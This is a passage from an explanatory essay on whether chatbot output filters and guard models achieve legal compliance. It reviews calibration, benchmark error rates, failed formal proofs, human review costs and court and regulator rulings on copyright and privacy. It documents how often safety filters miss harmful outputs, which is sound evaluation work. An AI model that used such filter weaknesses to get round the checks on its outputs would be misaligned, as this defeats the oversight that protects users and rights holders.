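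The formula works only if p is a real probability, and a filter's score often isn't. One reason is that developers usually test filters on sets in which about half the texts are violations. If a filter is perfectly calibrated on such a set, a score of 0.99 means that the odds of a violation are 99 to 1. In the chatbot's traffic, lawful answers outnumber violations by 9,999 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%. An operator who wants to act on answers with more than a 1% chance of being violations should therefore set the threshold at 0.99. Setting it at 0.01, as if the scores were real probabilities, would flag far too many answers.

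Researchers usually summarise calibration as expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the verdicts into groups by the filter's stated confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that were right, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total. Suppose a filter gives 800 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 200 with 70% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.06. A low ECE does not make a filter useful, because a program that passed every answer in the example with 99.99% confidence would have an ECE of zero and catch no violations.

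### What tests of general harm found in 2026

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven existing test sets into one benchmark of about 1,400 English texts, half of them harmful. Six general-purpose open models, four guard models and three further models for reference had to decide whether to flag each text. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | ECE |
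|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 0.146 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | not available |

OLMo had almost the same ECE as Qwen2.5-32B but missed six times as much. Llama's average combines two figures that differ even more, an ECE of 0.03 on harmful texts and 0.73 on harmless ones. Almost all the text a legal filter checks is harmless, so the second figure matters most to its operator.

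All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu corrected this by temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of each verdict's odds by a fixed number chosen using separate data. For Llama the number was 9.0, which lowers a confidence of 99.99% to about 74%. The correction reduced the models' expected calibration error (ECE) to between a third and a sixth of what it had been. It doesn't change how a model ranks the texts, and with a threshold of 0.5 it doesn't change any verdicts either, so Llama still flagged nearly everything.

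The four guard models were better calibrated than the average general-purpose model and raised fewer false alarms. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful texts, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

Hu also calculated which model's errors would do the least damage at different rates of harmful content, and found that it was OLMo when at most 5% of texts were harmful. That calculation leaves out the option of running no filter. On the same average error rates, whenever OLMo does less damage than Qwen2.5-32B, running no filter does less than either. With one violation in 10,000 answers, Qwen2.5-32B becomes worth running only when a miss does more damage than about 2,000 false alarms. Many of the harmless texts in the benchmark were chosen because they look harmful, so in ordinary traffic the models would raise fewer false alarms, and a filter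 would be worth running even if misses were somewhat less serious than that. The models tested are also well behind today's best.

#### Scores that leave no room for a threshold

A filter for rare violations has to work at a very low false positive rate, where some guard models fail. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* examined a guard model that reasons before each verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were practically zero or one. Raising the threshold therefore made little difference until the guard flagged almost nothing. When the researchers limited the false positive rate to 1%, the guard caught only about a tenth of the violations it normally caught.

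ResponseGuard, the faster filter proposed in the same paper, returns only a label and a score. Its expected calibration error was 0.043, and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.015. An operator can therefore choose among many thresholds, but the setting that stopped 95% of harmful answers midway also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones.

#### Errors made with high confidence

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, attribute overconfidence to the way developers train guard models. A guard that learns only to predict the word "safe" or "unsafe" can rely on a few suspicious phrases and ignore the rest of the text. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, has to account for the whole text. It estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe, and subtracts:

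score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

A positive score means "unsafe". On six test sets, LLaDA-Guard had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, and made fewer errors with more than 90% confidence. Its average F1 score was 0.849, about the same as WildGuard's 0.848, so the improvement was mainly in its confidence scores rather than its verdicts.

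The tests also included harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 3 judged 95% of them correctly, LLaDA-Guard 88%, the largest Qwen3Guard 80%, WildGuard 77% and the smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian 28%.

LLaDA-Guard's probabilities assume that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. An operator can correct for this by subtracting the logarithm of the ratio of lawful to unlawful answers. That logarithm is about 9.2 if one answer in 10,000 is a violation. However, few operators can measure the ratio.

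### Tests in specialised fields

Tests that deal with law might give a company better evidence. In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 2,275 prompts and answers on finance, medicine and law. Many are harmful in ways that only someone who knows the technical terms would notice. The table gives F1 scores for judging answers.

| Filter | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
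| ExpGuard | 96.7% | 86.2% | 92.4% |
| Aegis-Guard (stricter version) | 91.8% | 78.0% | 88.1% |
| WildGuard | 82.4% | 62.8% | 83.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.6% | 81.9% | 80.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 1.3% | 20.7% | 9.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | 0.6% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The scores near zero show that a good result on general harm guarantees little in other areas. Either of the last two services would have missed almost all bad legal advice.

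The 540 legal items are weak evidence about compliance. Three language models labelled them by vote, and the only experts who checked any labels were researchers employed by a bank, who checked the financial ones. They agreed with the models almost completely, but that doesn't show that a lawyer would agree with the legal labels. The items also concern harmful talk about law, which isn't necessarily unlawful. In one example, a user asks how to question potential jurors to exclude those with diverse viewpoints. The label is "harmful", and the explanation calls the aim "problematic" without naming a rule that the answer would break.

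*Poly-Guard* (2025) bases its tests on written policies from organisations including the bar associations of Texas and Washington, D.C. In three of its legal tests, AWS's Bedrock filter caught between 22% and 44% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged between 4% and 12% of harmless ones. LLM Guard, another filter, caught 51% to 65% of harmful requests with almost no false alarms. A bar association's policy is closer to law than a chatbot company's, but it governs lawyers, not the companies that run chatbots.

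### What the labels measure

Most benchmarks measure how closely a filter follows a particular policy. The seven datasets that Hu combined each have a different definition of what a filter should flag. One requires it to flag descriptions of immoral acts, such as breaking a promise, even though describing them is legal and the acts themselves may be too. Two language models relabelled 150 of the texts and agreed closely with the original labels, but they applied the same published policies. Their agreement confirms that the labels follow those policies, which may have little to do with a statute.

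*Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023) criticizes earlier hate-speech data because it did not refer to the law and could mix up different legal concepts. The researchers recruited ten volunteer legal experts to label posts against legal definitions.

Experts also disagree about which posts break the law. For *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), three experts, one of them a doctoral candidate in criminal law, judged which of 100 posts labelled hateful in an existing dataset a prosecutor could pursue in Italy and in Britain. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two who agreed most reached 0.59 for Italy and 0.61 for Britain. The experts differed over what counts as incitement and how to separate defamation from hate speech. If two experts agree only moderately, a filter that matches one perfectly will often contradict the other, so a reported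 recall of 95% depends on whose labels the developers used.

#### A test of defamation under the criminal code

One recent test set does use a statute. It contains 3,263 German tweets, each labelled for whether it falls under sections 185 to 187 of the German Criminal Code, which cover insult and defamation. About 13% of them do. The labels follow a scheme of six yes-or-no decisions derived from the code, such as whether the post targets an identifiable person or group and whether it contributes to a debate of public interest. Laypeople given instructions applied the scheme fairly reliably.

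Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, tested how well several open models detect criminal posts. At their best settings, the models missed between 26% and 57% of them. The most accurate, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, caught 74% of the criminal posts, and 44.5% of the posts it flagged were criminal. Gnadt and colleagues recommend using such models to sort posts for human review, not to make decisions alone.

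Those figures imply that Gemma wrongly flagged about 13% of lawful tweets. If it performed equally well on texts of which one in 10,000 was defamatory, only about one flag in 1,800 would be correct. The tweets come from a right-wing extremist network, and ordinary chatbot answers are much tamer, so the share of correct flags should be higher in practice, but nobody can calculate it from this test.

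Scores depended heavily on the instructions. GPT-5.5 had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for criminal and lawful posts) of 0.44 when it received only the section numbers and titles, and 0.72 when it received the six steps and similar examples. The nine-model vote by Steigerwald and colleagues reached 0.83 on a separate set of 577 tweets, so current methods can do the task.

Even this test leaves out false accusations, the kind of defamation that chatbots are best known for. The scheme stops when a post makes a claim of fact, because a court would need evidence from outside the text to decide whether the claim is true. Gnadt and colleagues had to answer yes or no in their own step-by-step labels, and they counted these undecided cases as not punishable. By that rule, ChatGPT's false story that Arve Hjalmar Holmen murdered his sons would count as lawful, and a filter could get a perfect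 score without catching any such accusation.

#### Copyright and privacy

No public test set appears to contain chatbot answers that lawyers have labelled as lawful or unlawful under copyright or privacy law. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* comes close for copyright, with thirteen measures for assessing infringement under EU law, but a language model does the scoring. The paper supports this choice by citing research in which GPT-4 usually agreed with people about the quality of chatbot answers and did well on the American bar exam. Neither result shows that a model can recognise infringement as a judge would.

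The usual privacy test sets mark names, addresses and other personal data, whether or not anyone was entitled to disclose them. The police reports described earlier are a partial exception because their redaction rule came from California law, but that rule doesn't cover consent or requests for erasure.

### Familiar tests and unfamiliar traffic

A filter can also score well because it was trained on texts similar to those in the test. WildGuard and Aegis-Guard were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same name, so Hu reports those results separately. On the German tweets, a simple program that gives each tweet the label of the most similar training tweet scored 0.64 on macro-F1, better than most of the smaller language models in most of their configurations. The program applies no definition of defamation and would probably do badly on posts about new people and events.

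Overlap between training and test data doesn't always explain a good score. ExpGuard outscored other classifiers on a test set that Choi and colleagues had produced in much the same way as its training data. When they removed the specialised training data, its F1 score for answers fell only from 92.7% to 92.0%, though its score for prompts fell from 93.3% to 85.3%.

Conditions also change after a filter goes into service. Users ask about new subjects, the company replaces the chat model, or somebody edits the filter's prompt. Even a trivial edit can change which errors the filter makes. Hu's models answered A to flag a text or B to leave it alone. When Hu swapped the letters, the balance between false alarms and misses reversed in 4 of 12 tests, all with Gemma or OLMo. An operator who made that edit without retesting could turn a filter that blocks too much into one that misses too much.

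### Checking a filter without reading the answers

Reading a sample of the traffic can reveal such changes, but some contracts and privacy rules forbid it. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested a substitute in which a second model receives the text and the filter's verdict and estimates whether the verdict is right, so no person has to read the traffic. The study used 13 public datasets, mostly of harmful requests and attacks on chatbots, and always tested the second model on a dataset it had not learned from. GPT-5.4 with ten examples gave the best results.

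| Guard model | Share of its verdicts that were right | Harmful texts missed | Share of verdicts that GPT-5.4 judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 2 billion parameters | 58% | 59% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 68% | 46% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 69% | 49% | 83% |

The last column shows a clear gain over assuming that every verdict is right. Part of that gain probably comes from GPT-5.4 being better at the original task than a small guard model. An operator who can afford to run GPT-5.4 on every text might do better to use it as the filter. For Granite Guardian, two of the three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 helped on 11 of the 13 datasets. One of the two exceptions was the only dataset containing only harmless requests, which is the closest to ordinary traffic.

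GPT-5.4 returned no probabilities. The smaller models that did were badly calibrated on unfamiliar data. Even the best had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.206, meaning its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. With an error that large, the scores can't be used to estimate how often a filter misses violations that occur once in 10,000 answers, and Faulkner and colleagues advise against treating them as estimates of accuracy in deployment. The scores were better at ranking verdicts from doubtful to safe.

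Some privacy rules also forbid letting a second model read the text. For that case, the researchers tried a noisy binary code that makes the text hard to reconstruct. With an allowed error rate of 10%, this method could accept 14% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts and fewer than 2% of the other two guards' verdicts.

### What the formal guarantees prove

All of these tests use samples, so none of them can rule out an error on the next text. In May 2026, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, proposed mathematical proofs that would cover whole regions of possible inputs. A neural classifier first turns a text into a list of numbers, x₁ to x_d, and its last step computes the score:

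score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b)

The numbers w and b are fixed after training, and the function σ converts any sum into a score between 0 and 1, with a larger sum always giving a larger score. The researchers ran 10,000 toxic texts through the classifier and drew a box around the resulting points, so that each x has a lowest and a highest value. The lowest possible score in the box combines the lowest x for every positive w with the highest x for every negative w. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

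Suppose a box has only two numbers, x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 1, with w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and b = 0. The lowest sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the proof succeeds. If x₂ could be as high as 4, the lowest sum would be −2 and the score 0.12, so the proof would fail.

Kezins and colleagues tried to prove that each of the three classifiers they trained would flag every point in a box around the known toxic texts. The proof failed for all three at every threshold they tried, and also when they divided the texts into clusters with a smaller box around each. A failed proof alone doesn't mean that a toxic text gets through, because a point inside a box need not correspond to any real text. But the researchers found known toxic texts that scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. The proof for a single box around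 all the known texts must fail if the classifier misses even one of them.

The largest classifier, based on Llama 3.1, caught all 100 toxic texts in an ordinary test and wrongly flagged 3 of 100 harmless ones. A perfect result on 100 toxic texts is compatible with missing up to about 3% of such texts in general.

The paper also offers a weaker guarantee based on probability. It fits bell-shaped distributions to the toxic points and calculates how much of each distribution lies above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two errors, the share was 90% for the classifier based on GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT, an older language model. A lower threshold raised BERT's share to 100%, but 37% of its flags in the ordinary test were then wrong. These shares hold for points drawn from the fitted distributions, and real texts may not follow them.

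Even a successful proof would cover only the classifier's last step, and only texts that fall inside the region. For Llama, a single box contained 23% of the toxic texts that the researchers had held back. The proof would give no guarantee about types of harm missing from the collection, and Kezins and colleagues give privacy violations as an example. A collection of toxic texts can't provide a guarantee about copied songs either. Under common cryptographic assumptions, a filter with much less computing power than the model it checks also cannot catch every harmful output.

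### Can people handle the uncertain cases?

People who favour filters reply that a filter can refer doubtful cases to a person or a better model, which researchers call abstention. The table shows how the error rate fell in two of the studies when the filter referred the half of cases where its confidence was lowest.

| Filter | Error on all cases | Error on the cases it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
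| Gemma 2 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| OLMo 2 | 32.1% | 24.7% |
| ResponseGuard, text only | 15.3% | 4.1% |

The gain from referring cases depends on how well a filter's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. OLMo gained little because it missed many harmful texts with high confidence. In Hu's tests, the probabilities that the models assigned to their verdicts separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than the confidence they stated on a scale from 1 to 10, even though the stated confidence was better calibrated. An operator who plans to refer cases should therefore choose a filter by this separation rather than by its calibration.

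Operators can use the scores in *CorrectGuard* in the same way. The guards' error rate across all verdicts was 33% to 44%. With the best of the second models, an operator could accept 24% to 36% of the verdicts while keeping the error rate among them at 10% or less. The remaining 64% to 76% would still need another check.

These are real improvements, but a service with 10 million answers cannot refer half of them to reviewers. Referring only the flagged answers, 100,940 in the first example, is more realistic. At one minute each, reviewing them would take 1,682 hours, or about 210 eight-hour working days. If the 10 million answers are one day's traffic, the company needs about 210 reviewers, or about 23 at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Reviewers who see only one real violation in every 106 flagged answers may also stop looking closely.

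Reviewing flagged answers removes false alarms but does not catch the 50 violations that the filter passed. To find any of those, the company would also have to send reviewers the answers that scored just below the threshold, and it would still miss violations that scored well below it. Reviewers also need legal knowledge, and the disagreement among experts suggests that they will not always agree. Abstention works best where a missed violation would be much worse than the burden of getting a second opinion.

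### What a convincing evaluation would contain

A convincing evaluation would test the service as it runs, including the chat model, the filter's version, prompt and threshold, and what happens when the filter is unavailable. Like the tests proposed for copied text and personal data, it would use the service's own answers, but only those sampled after the developers had finished adjusting the filter. Where privacy rules forbid reading the answers users receive, volunteers could use the service for ordinary tasks and agree to share the results.

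Lawyers would label the answers without knowing the filter's result, as in the test for copied text, but separately for each law and country. The company should report how often the lawyers disagreed. If they agree on only 80% of the difficult cases, a two-percentage-point difference between filters' scores on those cases means very little.

Measuring how many violations the filter misses takes the most work. In the first example, the filter passes 9,899,060 answers, of which 50 are violations. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, lawyers would have to read about 600,000 randomly chosen passed answers and find no violations. They can reduce the work by reading a larger share of the answers that scored just below the threshold and weighting the results to account for this. They should still read some answers with very low scores, because violations that the classifier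 confidently misjudged appear only there.

The results should include recall, the false positive rate and precision at the threshold in use, with margins of error, and calibration at the real rate of violations. They should also include the number of cases referred to people and how often those people were right. The figures would be easier to interpret alongside results for no filter at all, given a stated weight for each type of error, and for a simple program, such as a blocklist or the nearest-neighbour method that did well on the German tweets. The company would then repeat a smaller version of the test whenever it changed the model, the filter or the prompt, using new texts each time so that nobody could tune the filter to the old ones.

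## Do regulators and courts accept a filter as compliance?

Even a filter that had passed such an evaluation would answer only some legal claims. Suppose the songwriter whose verse turned up in the Lindqvist speech sues the company. The company's output filter could affect the case in four ways:

- It may prevent the breach. If the filter removes the verse, there is no infringing output to sue over.
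- It may count as reasonable care. The filter missed this verse, but the company had tested it and closed the known gaps, so the court does not hold the company responsible.
- It may reduce the remedy. The songwriter wins, but the court lets the company improve its filter instead of withdrawing the model.
- It may be irrelevant because the breach lies elsewhere. The songwriter sues over the copy in the model's weights, which the filter leaves in place.

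### Where a filter prevents the breach

The strongest American example is Bartz v. Anthropic, in which three authors sued Anthropic in the US District Court for the Northern District of California for copying their books to train Claude. In the *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the judge assumed that the trained models contained "compressed" copies of the books and could have reproduced them almost word for word. But Anthropic used software to filter both users' inputs and the models' outputs. The authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy.

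The judge compared this software to Google's limits on its book search, which showed each user only short extracts and so kept people from reading whole books. He held that training the models was fair use because it was highly transformative, meaning it used the books for a new purpose.

The order is weak evidence that the filter worked. Nobody had claimed that it failed, so the judge did not need to examine how much it missed. If users had seen infringing outputs, he wrote, the authors "would have a different case", and they could still bring one. The researchers who extracted novels from commercial systems later that summer also tested Claude. Similar evidence about these authors' books could support such a claim.

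It is also unclear how much the fair use ruling depended on the filter. The judge called training transformative regardless of how much the models had memorised, which suggests the filter mattered little. But he repeatedly stressed that no infringing output had reached the public, so a developer without a filter could not safely rely on the ruling.

The order also leaves open whether a company may copy books to build a filter, because neither side raised the copies that Anthropic might have used for its own. The same question would arise for a company that added songs to a matching filter's index without a licence, since it would have to copy them. The filter also couldn't help Anthropic defend downloading more than seven million pirated books for a permanent library. The judge held that Anthropic had no right to use pirated copies for that purpose, whatever Claude output.

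#### When a filtered service may fall outside the GDPR

European data protection regulators also accept that measures around a model can prevent a breach, but they ask for proof. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, dealt with the model itself in its Opinion 28/2024. The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) explains that a model trained on personal data can count as anonymous, and so fall outside the GDPR, only if it is highly unlikely that anyone could identify people from the model's weights or extract their data by querying it. A model designed to produce information about people in its training data does not qualify. Regulators decide case by case, but the CNIL considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data.

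According to the CNIL, the use of a service built on such a model may fall outside the GDPR, even though the model does not, if the measures around the model make the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data insignificant. An output filter is one such measure. The provider must also make it impossible for users to obtain the model itself, and can restrict access and watch for attacks.

Suppose a developer's model has memorised Marta Lindqvist's address. The developer runs a well-protected chatbot on it and also sells a copy of the weights to a hospital. Even if nobody could get the address out of the chatbot, the developer would still have GDPR duties for the model it holds and supplies. The hospital would need its own measures and analysis.

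The CNIL expects attack tests for most models and for every service that relies on filters and similar measures. It recommends that testers start with simple attacks and move on to harder ones, and it warns that resistance to one type of attack is no evidence of resistance to another. The provider has to consider what an outsider could reasonably do, given the cost, the time, the other information available and the current state of the art, including known ways around output filters. A chatbot open to everyone may therefore have to withstand more than a tool that a few employees use.

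Few general-purpose chatbots are likely to meet this standard with a filter alone. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, for example, missed more than half of the home addresses in the company's own test. A filter that misses this many can't reduce the likelihood of leaking a memorised address to an insignificant level, though the service may still meet the standard if the model has memorised very little.

If a provider wrongly concludes that the GDPR does not apply and somebody extracts personal data, the provider may have to notify the CNIL within 72 hours and, where the risk is high, inform the people concerned. In serious cases the CNIL may require it to retrain or remove the model. Good test records can protect a provider after its safeguards have failed, because it may escape liability if it did a sufficient, documented analysis, an unforeseeable advance made the extraction possible, and it then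 responded properly.

### Where a filter counts as reasonable care

The EU's highest court may soon decide how much such care matters in disputes with news publishers. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, sued Google over answers its chatbot Gemini gave between June 2023 and May 2024. Gemini can fetch web pages while answering and base the answer on them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Removing an article from the training data would not prevent Gemini from copying it from a fetched page, but checking the answer could.

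The claim rests on the EU's press publishers' right, which covers online use of news articles, not on copyright in the articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union, proposed an answer on November 3, 2026. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the court's press release, sets out two factors. One is whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall. The other is whether the chatbot's response merely reports the facts or reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

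Szpunar would hold the provider responsible for such uses if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. The second condition gives a filter legal weight even when it occasionally fails, but the first limits that weight. A service whose business is to replace visits to news sites probably could not use a filter as a defence, whereas a general-purpose chatbot that let one copied passage through would have a better case. National courts would probably have to decide how many infringing answers an "effective" filter may miss.

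A filter that looks only for long runs of identical words would probably not be enough. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports Szpunar's view that paraphrasing alone does not make an answer lawful. A provider knows which pages the chatbot has just fetched, so it can compare the answer with them. But deciding whether a reader still needs the original takes more than counting matching words.

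A legal filter may pass an answer that a sensible reader would reject, as Like Company's own example shows. A user asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and 15 metres wide and reported criticism of the plan, but neither was in the article. According to Rijo, Szpunar thinks this answer probably did not infringe the publisher's right. A filter for press rights should have let through an answer that a filter for accuracy should have stopped.

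The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Developers that sign its copyright chapter commit to appropriate and proportionate technical measures that keep their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, and to prohibiting infringing uses in their terms. The commitment covers models they supply to other companies, so a filter on the developer's own chatbot isn't enough. The code doesn't prescribe a technique, and a developer could combine a filter with refusal training or with removing duplicates from the training data. Signing helps a developer show that it has the copyright policy the EU's AI Act requires, but doesn't protect it from a songwriter's copyright lawsuit.

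#### China's lists and pass rates

China's security standards come closest to prescribing the filter itself. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, specified the size of keyword lists and test banks and the scores a service must reach on the tests. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that takes the same general approach, took effect on November 1, 2025. The table gives the main figures from the 2024 document.

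| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 keywords |
| Classifiers | Cover all 31 listed risks |
| Bank of test questions | At least 2,000 questions |
| Answers to a sample of at least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Sample of at least 300 questions that the service should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| Sample of at least 300 questions that it should answer | At most 5% refused |

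People, keyword searches and classifiers each check the answers to the test questions, and the 90% minimum applies to each check. The listed risks include political content that the state prohibits, discrimination, intellectual property infringement and privacy violations. The document covers more than output filters, because developers also use the keywords and classifiers to clean training data, and services use them to check user input.

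The limit on refusals is useful because it prevents a service from passing by blocking everything. Neither the CNIL nor the EU code gives a figure for how much lawful text a filter may withhold. But the pass rates measure the whole service on prepared questions, not the filter's recall in ordinary use. They are also averages. If 1,000 questions were spread evenly over the 31 risks, each risk would have about 32. A service could then fail every question on three risks, possibly including privacy, and still pass with just over 90%.

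The "T" in the new standard's number marks it as recommended, but a company that follows it has a much better chance of passing the security assessment that China requires before many public chatbots can launch. The standard therefore defines what the regulator regards as adequate care. Following it does not make an answer lawful if that answer violates someone's copyright or privacy.

### Where a filter reduces the remedy

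When someone asks a company to erase or correct their data, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, prefers that the company retrain its model, but accepts a filter of proven effectiveness where retraining would be disproportionate.

That depends on how sensitive the data are, what harm their disclosure could do, and how much the remedy would cost the company. In one of the CNIL's examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a large language model that correctly describes public figures' roles. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining is very expensive. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and the company must in principle propose a solution. The CNIL also gives false claims that a person has committed a crime or died as a reason to object. By that measure, Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint about the invented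 murders would be among the more serious.

A filter can also serve as a stopgap. The GDPR gives a company one month to respond to a request, which it can extend by two months if requests are complex or numerous. A developer that retrains twice a year could filter the outputs until the next retraining. It would then have to give customers the new version and could require them by contract to stop using the old one.

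The CNIL ties this leniency to the current state of the art and warns that companies may later have to grant requests they can refuse today. Better unlearning methods could therefore make it harder to justify a filter by the cost of retraining. The leniency doesn't cover text that a chatbot looks up in a database, where the company can usually find and delete the person's data directly.

#### The guardrail agreement in Concord v. Anthropic

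In one US case, a filter has taken the place of a court order, at least temporarily. Music publishers including Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic over song lyrics and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. In January 2025, the two sides agreed that Anthropic would keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and apply similar ones to new models. The publishers could report failures, which Anthropic would investigate. The judge approved the agreement, which settled the part of the request about outputs. Anthropic did not admit infringement, and the agreement did not resolve the claims about training or past outputs.

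In March 2026, the publishers asked for a ruling on both. Their motion covers 499 songs, and they argue that neither the training nor the outputs were fair use (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replied in April with its own motion, arguing that training on lyrics is fair use and that its users, not Anthropic, cause any lyrics to appear in the outputs (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

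If the judge accepts the argument about users, Anthropic could avoid direct liability for the outputs regardless of how good its filter was. Otherwise, the filter might still affect the damages. American law generally allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 499 songs, the upper limit would be about $15 million, or about $75 million if the infringement was wilful. A company that had maintained and tested a filter could use it as evidence that it did not infringe deliberately, but a filter it knew was failing could have the opposite effect.

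Whether a filter is enough also depends on which outputs the case covers. At a hearing in October 2026, the judge said that "mash-up" lyrics from Claude might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a later hearing she complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs in dispute, and called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery". If only close copies infringe, a matching filter with the songs in its index can find nearly all of them. If some mash-ups also infringe, Anthropic would need a detector that can tell lawful mash-ups from unlawful ones.

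These questions also remain open in a separate suit over lyrics to more than 20,000 songs. In early November, a California judge dismissed the publishers' claims but allowed them to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

### Where the breach lies elsewhere

A Munich court has twice treated a song memorised by a model as a copy in itself, so even a perfect output filter would not be enough for compliance. GEMA, which collects licence fees for composers, songwriters and music publishers in Germany, brought both cases.

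The first case, GEMA v. OpenAI, concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI infringed copyright both by memorising the lyrics in its models and by reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI agreed that it had used the lyrics for training but denied that the models contained copies. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to very simple questions, such as what the refrain of a named song was. Because the texts were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence, the court concluded that the songs were fixed in the weights, even though GEMA could not identify which weights held them.

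A filter that blocked the lyrics would have made it harder for GEMA to prove that the model contained them, because GEMA relied on the outputs as evidence. By the court's reasoning, however, the copy in the weights would still have infringed. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court thought the exception so clearly did not apply that it saw no need to consult the EU's Court of Justice. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

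In the second case, the same chamber extended its reasoning from lyrics to music. On July 31, 2026, it ruled against Suno, an American company whose program generates songs from a short description. Conventus Law lists four acts that the court prohibited involving six compositions. The right-hand column is an assessment of what an output filter could do about each act.

| Prohibited act | Could an output filter prevent it? |
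|---|---|
| Copying the songs for training in the United States | No |
| Memorising them in the model in Germany | No |
| Making them available to the public by offering the model | Arguably, if nobody could obtain them through the service |
| Reproducing them in the outputs and making those available | Yes, if it recognised them |

According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared Suno's model to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording. Both formats discard some of the original, but people still regard the result as a copy. The court also found that Suno had circumvented YouTube's download restrictions to get the songs. It ordered the company to stop making the songs available and to disclose its revenues, and will set damages later. In early September the deadline for an appeal had not passed.

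The German and American courts disagree more about the law than about the technology. The judge in Bartz also assumed that the models contained copies of the books, but considered the copying a fair use, and the outputs were not in dispute because of the filter. The Munich court applied American law to Suno's training in the United States and rejected fair use, on facts that included the circumvention of YouTube's restrictions. A filter might therefore help a developer defend the whole service in the United States, while in Germany it would mainly prevent further infringing outputs and limit the damages for them.

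A developer in Germany would need either a licence for the copy in the weights or a model that had not memorised the song. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that GEMA wants to charge separately for training and outputs. A company that paid for both would have no reason to block those songs.

Other courts may not follow the Munich court. The Freelance reports that the Suno ruling directly contradicts a British court's decision in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI. Lemley and Cooper think that, under current law, American courts will most likely find a copy in a model only if people can easily extract the work, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy. Under that test, a filter might even help against a claim about the weights, if the court looked at the service people use rather than the bare model. This argument would not help a developer who publishes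 the weights.

### The decisions still to come

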